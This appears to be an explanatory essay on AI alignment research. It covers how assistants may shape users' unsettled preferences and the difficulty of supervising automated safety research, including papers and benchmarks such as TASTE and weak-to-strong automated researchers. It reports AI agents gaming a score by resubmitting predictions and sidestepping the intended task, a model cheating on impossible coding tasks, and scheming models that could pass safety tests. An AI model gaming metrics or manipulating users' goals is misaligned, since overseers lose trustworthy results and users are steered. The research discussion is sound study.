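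The two gambles have almost the same average payoff, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer one when offered the pair, but name a higher price for the riskier one when asked what each is worth. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they name a price.

No consistent ranking of the gambles fits both answers, so an assistant that treated them as evidence about a fixed θ would have trouble. It could treat one answer as a mistake, but neither is obviously wrong. If people construct some preferences while answering, the choice of question helps determine V itself.

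Some of what people want is fixed before anyone asks them. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a shopper is allergic to gluten, and no way of asking will change that. Someone booking a restaurant usually knows how many people are coming. People are more likely to construct their preferences when they have little experience or have to weigh very different things against each other, as when they choose the tone of a farewell speech or decide between a warm place and an empty one.

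An assistant has the most influence when the user has not settled the goal. Suppose the head of personnel at the bank asks for help with the farewell speech and has no tone in mind. One assistant starts with a comic draft and another with a solemn one. She revises whichever she gets, grows attached to it and gives the assistant the top rating. Neither assistant has lied to her or pressured her, but the first draft may have determined what kind of speech the manager hears.

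Training could make this worse. The reward in Ma and colleagues' open-universe game is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. An assistant that persuaded the person buying cake ingredients to want candles and a card too, and bought all of them, would receive a higher reward than one that bought only the ingredients. Kim and colleagues' reward has a similar weakness if a developer applies it to real people, because it increases with each new requirement that a user adopts.

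### When influence is legitimate

An assistant cannot avoid influencing someone who has not made up their mind, since even a blank page and a list of questions will affect what the person decides. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore looked for tests that separate acceptable influence from manipulation.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed judging a preference by its history. Roughly, a preference is someone's own if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to how it came about. The bank could apply this test by telling the head of personnel that the assistant began with a comic draft because most users rate those highly, and then asking whether she still wants a comic speech. This is easy and would expose some crude tricks. But people readily find reasons for what they have already chosen, and a skilled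 enough manipulator could also make them approve of the manipulation.

Another approach compares the person's new preferences with those they would have developed without the system. Micah Carroll and colleagues suggested this for recommender systems in 2022, treating the natural shift in users' tastes as one possible standard of safety. But people left alone may stay ignorant. If the assistant tells the head of personnel that the manager hates public jokes, she will write something different from what she would otherwise have written, though she would probably be grateful.

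A developer can also use a kind of metamorphic test to check how much the outcome depends on arbitrary choices. The assistant shows half of its users the comic draft first and the other half the solemn one. If the first group mostly ends up with comic speeches and the second with solemn ones, the order has a large effect on the outcome. This test doesn't require a theory of what people really want, but it cannot detect an assistant that pushes everyone towards comedy whatever the order. It also requires real users, because an assistant tested on simulated users with fixed goals would pass automatically.

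Asking people to rate the outcome does not settle the matter either, because the conversation may have changed the standard they use. Suppose the head of personnel would have given these ratings out of 10:

| | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Solemn speech | 6 | 4 |
| Comic speech | 3 | 9 |

The conversation took her from a speech worth 4 to one worth 9 by her later ratings, but from 6 to 3 by her earlier ones. An assistant that maximises later ratings has an incentive to make people as easy to please as possible, while one that keeps to the earlier ratings could never help anyone discover a talent for comedy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was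 too cautious to be useful.

The ratings could be the same whether the assistant reminded her of three funny stories about the manager or repeatedly told her that she was hilarious. Only the stories would give her a reason to prefer a comic speech. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read the conversation and judge whether what changed her mind was true and relevant to the speech.

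## AI safety research: tasks on which experts disagree

AI companies plan to have AI systems do a growing share of AI safety research, because human researchers may be too few and too slow once AI also speeds up the development of new models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines how this might happen. Developers build AI agents that can do experimental safety work, such as writing code and designing tests, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. These agents help establish that the next, more capable generation is not scheming either, and each generation takes over more of the work. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility for the research.

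Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because much of the work is hard to check. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack both, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what makes an image a picture of a bus, but people easily recognize one. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

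One example of flawed judgement is the aether, the substance through which most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled, although they had no good evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon it. Safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake. If they wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the error.

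### How good papers could add up to a wrong conclusion

The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Nobody can safely measure this probability by giving the model a chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement hard to supervise. Agents trained on people's flawed verdicts about such work will learn the flaws.

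Human researchers make these mistakes too, but training an agent to win reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 conspicuous mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 conspicuous and 90 subtle mistakes remain. The papers are better, with half as many mistakes, but reviewers would catch only 18 of the remaining 100, compared with 100 of the original 200. A favourable review is therefore weaker evidence that any remaining problems are small.

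Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents could produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow.

Even if every paper is sound, people may combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. The test in each paper always passes a model that is not scheming, and wrongly passes a scheming one 20% of the time. If m is the probability that a scheming model would pass all the tests, then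 after it has passed them

P(scheming) = 0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5) = m / (1 + m).

If the tests fail independently, m is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every test would pass a scheming model. If the theory is right, each test misses a scheming model 11% of the time, independently of the others. Each test on its own still misses a scheming model about 20% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11), but m rises to just over 0.1.

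| Tests the model has passed | Probability that it is scheming |
|---|---|
| One | 16.7% |
| Ten with independent errors | 0.00001% |
| Ten that share the theory | 9.1% |
| Ten that share the theory and one that does not | 2.0% |

A thousand more papers based on the same theory could not bring the probability below 9%, but a single test that does not depend on that theory brings it down to 2%. Looking for evidence with different assumptions requires knowing which assumptions the papers share, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of them to be unknown. Agents built from the same model would add more shared errors, as happens when language models write several versions of a program. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its choice.

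Bowkis and colleagues argue that these dangers exist but do not measure them. They cite misbehaviour by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. They also acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the examples show that agents produce misleading work, but not that it would get past a careful reviewer.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

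Bowkis and colleagues say that choosing which research to do is also hard to supervise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models do part of this task by asking them which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was why defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and assigned four to each question. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, and another four to discuss it.

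The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase the researchers' overall agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, where it was 68%. That figure comes from 65 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

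Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work on other models, which an experiment might settle. But in 21% they weighed or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, which two researchers could do even if they agreed on every fact about it.

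### What the benchmark's labels mean

To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They included pairs that answered different questions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Using scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, they estimate that an experienced researcher would choose the labelled proposal 77% of the time.

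As of August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time with the most reasoning and 48% with the least. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, roughly 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on that. This mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, so the gap between its overall score and the experts' probably exaggerates how far its judgement of research lags behind theirs.

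Filtering for agreement makes the labels more dependable, but it also removes most of the cases on which experts disagree, which are the ones that make the task fuzzy. A score of 77% would show that a model recognises proposals that an expert finds clearly better, but the model might still be no help with a close decision. Keeping every pair would not have solved this, since a label that another expert rejects half the time cannot be used to tell whether a model is right.

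The labels also record which proposal researchers prefer, not which would lead to better research. A panel of 19th-century physicists might have agreed strongly about the best way to study the aether, which does not exist. Finding out which proposal was better would require carrying out both, and someone would still have to judge the results. Baig and colleagues chose preferences because a model that predicts them well could stand in for researchers' feedback. This is a sensible use, but the model would also reproduce any mistakes the researchers share. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' past judgements, the models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

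*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses later published research as a substitute for the right answer. Models wrote proposals from the scientific literature available in 2025, which were then compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This standard does not depend on a panel's opinions, but it would penalise an excellent proposal that nobody else had thought of.

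### Automated researchers with a score to raise

AI agents do much better on safety problems when success can be measured with a numerical score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a weak "teacher" model supplies the training labels for a stronger "student" model. The teacher represents people, and the student represents a future model that is more capable than people. The aim is for the student to learn the intended task from the teacher's labels without copying the teacher's mistakes.

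The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 75%. The student has gained 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

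Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies is better, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days. They proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, at a total cost of about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

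The 0.97 should be read with some caution. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and see each one's score on the test data. With enough attempts, some methods will score well by luck, and agents exploited this by trying different random seeds. Agents also found ways to avoid the intended problem. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In a coding task, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

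Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the methods work. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method got about half as much. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker for code. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products, and found an improvement of half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, so Anthropic had not yet tested the 0.97 method at that scale.

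In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including sycophancy and deception. For each kind, they tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers then tested the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. Gains from tuning on a single benchmark did not carry over in this way.

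The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but the method still passed the check for side effects because the test was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance.

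Both studies depend on a reference output or something close to one. Calculating the PGR requires correct labels for the ceiling, and in the chat task those labels are recorded preferences. A question such as whether a safety assessment is sound would have no ceiling to measure.

### Making more of the research measurable

Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong study, thinks researchers can achieve a lot without solving this. He concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. But researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They can use the PGR for weak-to-strong training. For deployed models, they can use automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Elsewhere, they could write a rubric and refine it until it became difficult to exploit.

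Leike also thinks people need only a model that is as good as they are at safety research and that they can trust to do it, which is a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. People can still read and understand the work of a model at that level. If the model has poor taste in ideas, it can try many and keep those that work. The weak-to-strong results support this last point, since the agents succeeded partly by running many experiments.

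Leike's argument that judgements of taste take up very little of researchers' time is weaker. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon but determine the next six months' work. Small judgements are also hard to separate from the measurable work. In an automated audit, for example, someone has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation. A reader of his post objected that such decisions occur throughout the research process, so checking them all would be impractical, and that closely related models would tend to get the same ones wrong.

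In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they interpret experiments, make predictions and test them, or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly poor record of judging conceptual research, but he puts much of safety research under normal science, where their record is good.

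He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, agents could run many experiments on debate, or insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of help let people spot them. They could also study how models behave on tasks slightly harder than their training tasks. A method that worked in all these experiments would deserve more trust on questions whose answers nobody can check.

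Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues agree that a safety case for an automated researcher requires someone to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith accepts that this makes the safety case partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do it without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues count this step among those where errors are most likely to go unnoticed, and they doubt that current oversight methods can help. A debate can break an argument into parts for people to judge, but someone still has to combine the resulting probabilities, which may depend on one another. If the ten papers in the earlier example reported Carlsmith's experiments, all ten could be correct and the estimate of risk could still be far too low.

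### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers might avoid some of these problems if models trained mostly on checkable tasks also became good at fuzzy ones. Models write well, but this is poor evidence that skill carries over to tasks on which human feedback is unreliable because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, writing is easy to supervise, so people can train models on it directly.

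Recent tests of research taste suggest that working towards a score and working without one are at least partly separate skills. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems, each with a score to improve. The model designed the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score, and the expert's experiments used 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Two months earlier, its predecessor, Opus 5, had been indistinguishable from guessing on the TASTE benchmark, which has no score to improve.

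The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. For example, TasteVal lets a model learn from the results of its experiments, while TASTE has it judge a written plan. But the contrast also appears within a single field, political science. Hall and Myers (2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

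None of these results is a direct test of transfer. An experiment could train two copies of a model, one of them on many additional checkable tasks, and compare their judgement on fuzzy ones. To score it, researchers would need fuzzy tasks whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that specialists can judge but other people cannot, and research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Carlsmith describes a similar test with three levels of difficulty. A model trains on the first level, and researchers see how it does on the second before trusting it on the third, which they cannot check. Either experiment would provide much better evidence than there is now, but applying the results to questions that nobody can judge would still be an extrapolation.

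Developers can also train fuzzy skills directly. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers philosophers, lawyers and other experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months' work, which includes building tests and training tasks for questions with "no single checkable answer". However, *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming. If so, training models to judge safety research better could also make them more likely to scheme.

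### Doing without a single target

All these proposals assume there is a right answer to approximate, even if nobody can check it. Yongquan Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, assumes instead that the "true target" does not exist in the world as an object that everyone could access. Yang would replace the single authoritative label with "Democratic Supervision", in which experts, machine learning practitioners and sometimes non-experts all contribute. Their views may be combined, negotiated or left side by side. Each training example then gets several "inaccurate true targets", each capturing only part of what matters.

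Suppose four researchers give one safety proposal scores of 5, 5, 2 and 2, and another 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both average 3.5, but two researchers prefer the first proposal and two prefer the second. A single label for the better proposal would match only two of the researchers' preferences, and the averages would make it look as if nobody had a preference. A benchmark that kept all four opinions, instead of discarding pairs on which researchers disagree, could give a model credit for predicting the split and explaining why it occurred.

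The approach still requires authority, because someone has to choose the contributors and decide how to combine their views. Yang also applies the assumption that no true target exists more widely than necessary. In Yang's demonstration, a system marks bicycle lanes in photographs of streets, and the experimenters treat themselves as non-experts for whom there is no true target. But a street usually either has a bicycle lane or doesn't, even if nobody on the team knows which. Assuming that there is no answer may still be a useful way to begin when nobody on the team knows it.

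Some questions that divide safety researchers may have no right answer, such as how much novelty should count in a proposal. For these, recording several views is more honest than picking one. Other questions are factual, such as whether the next model is scheming. If three experts think the model is safe and one thinks it is scheming, their views are evidence about a fact, and the developer still has to decide whether to release it.
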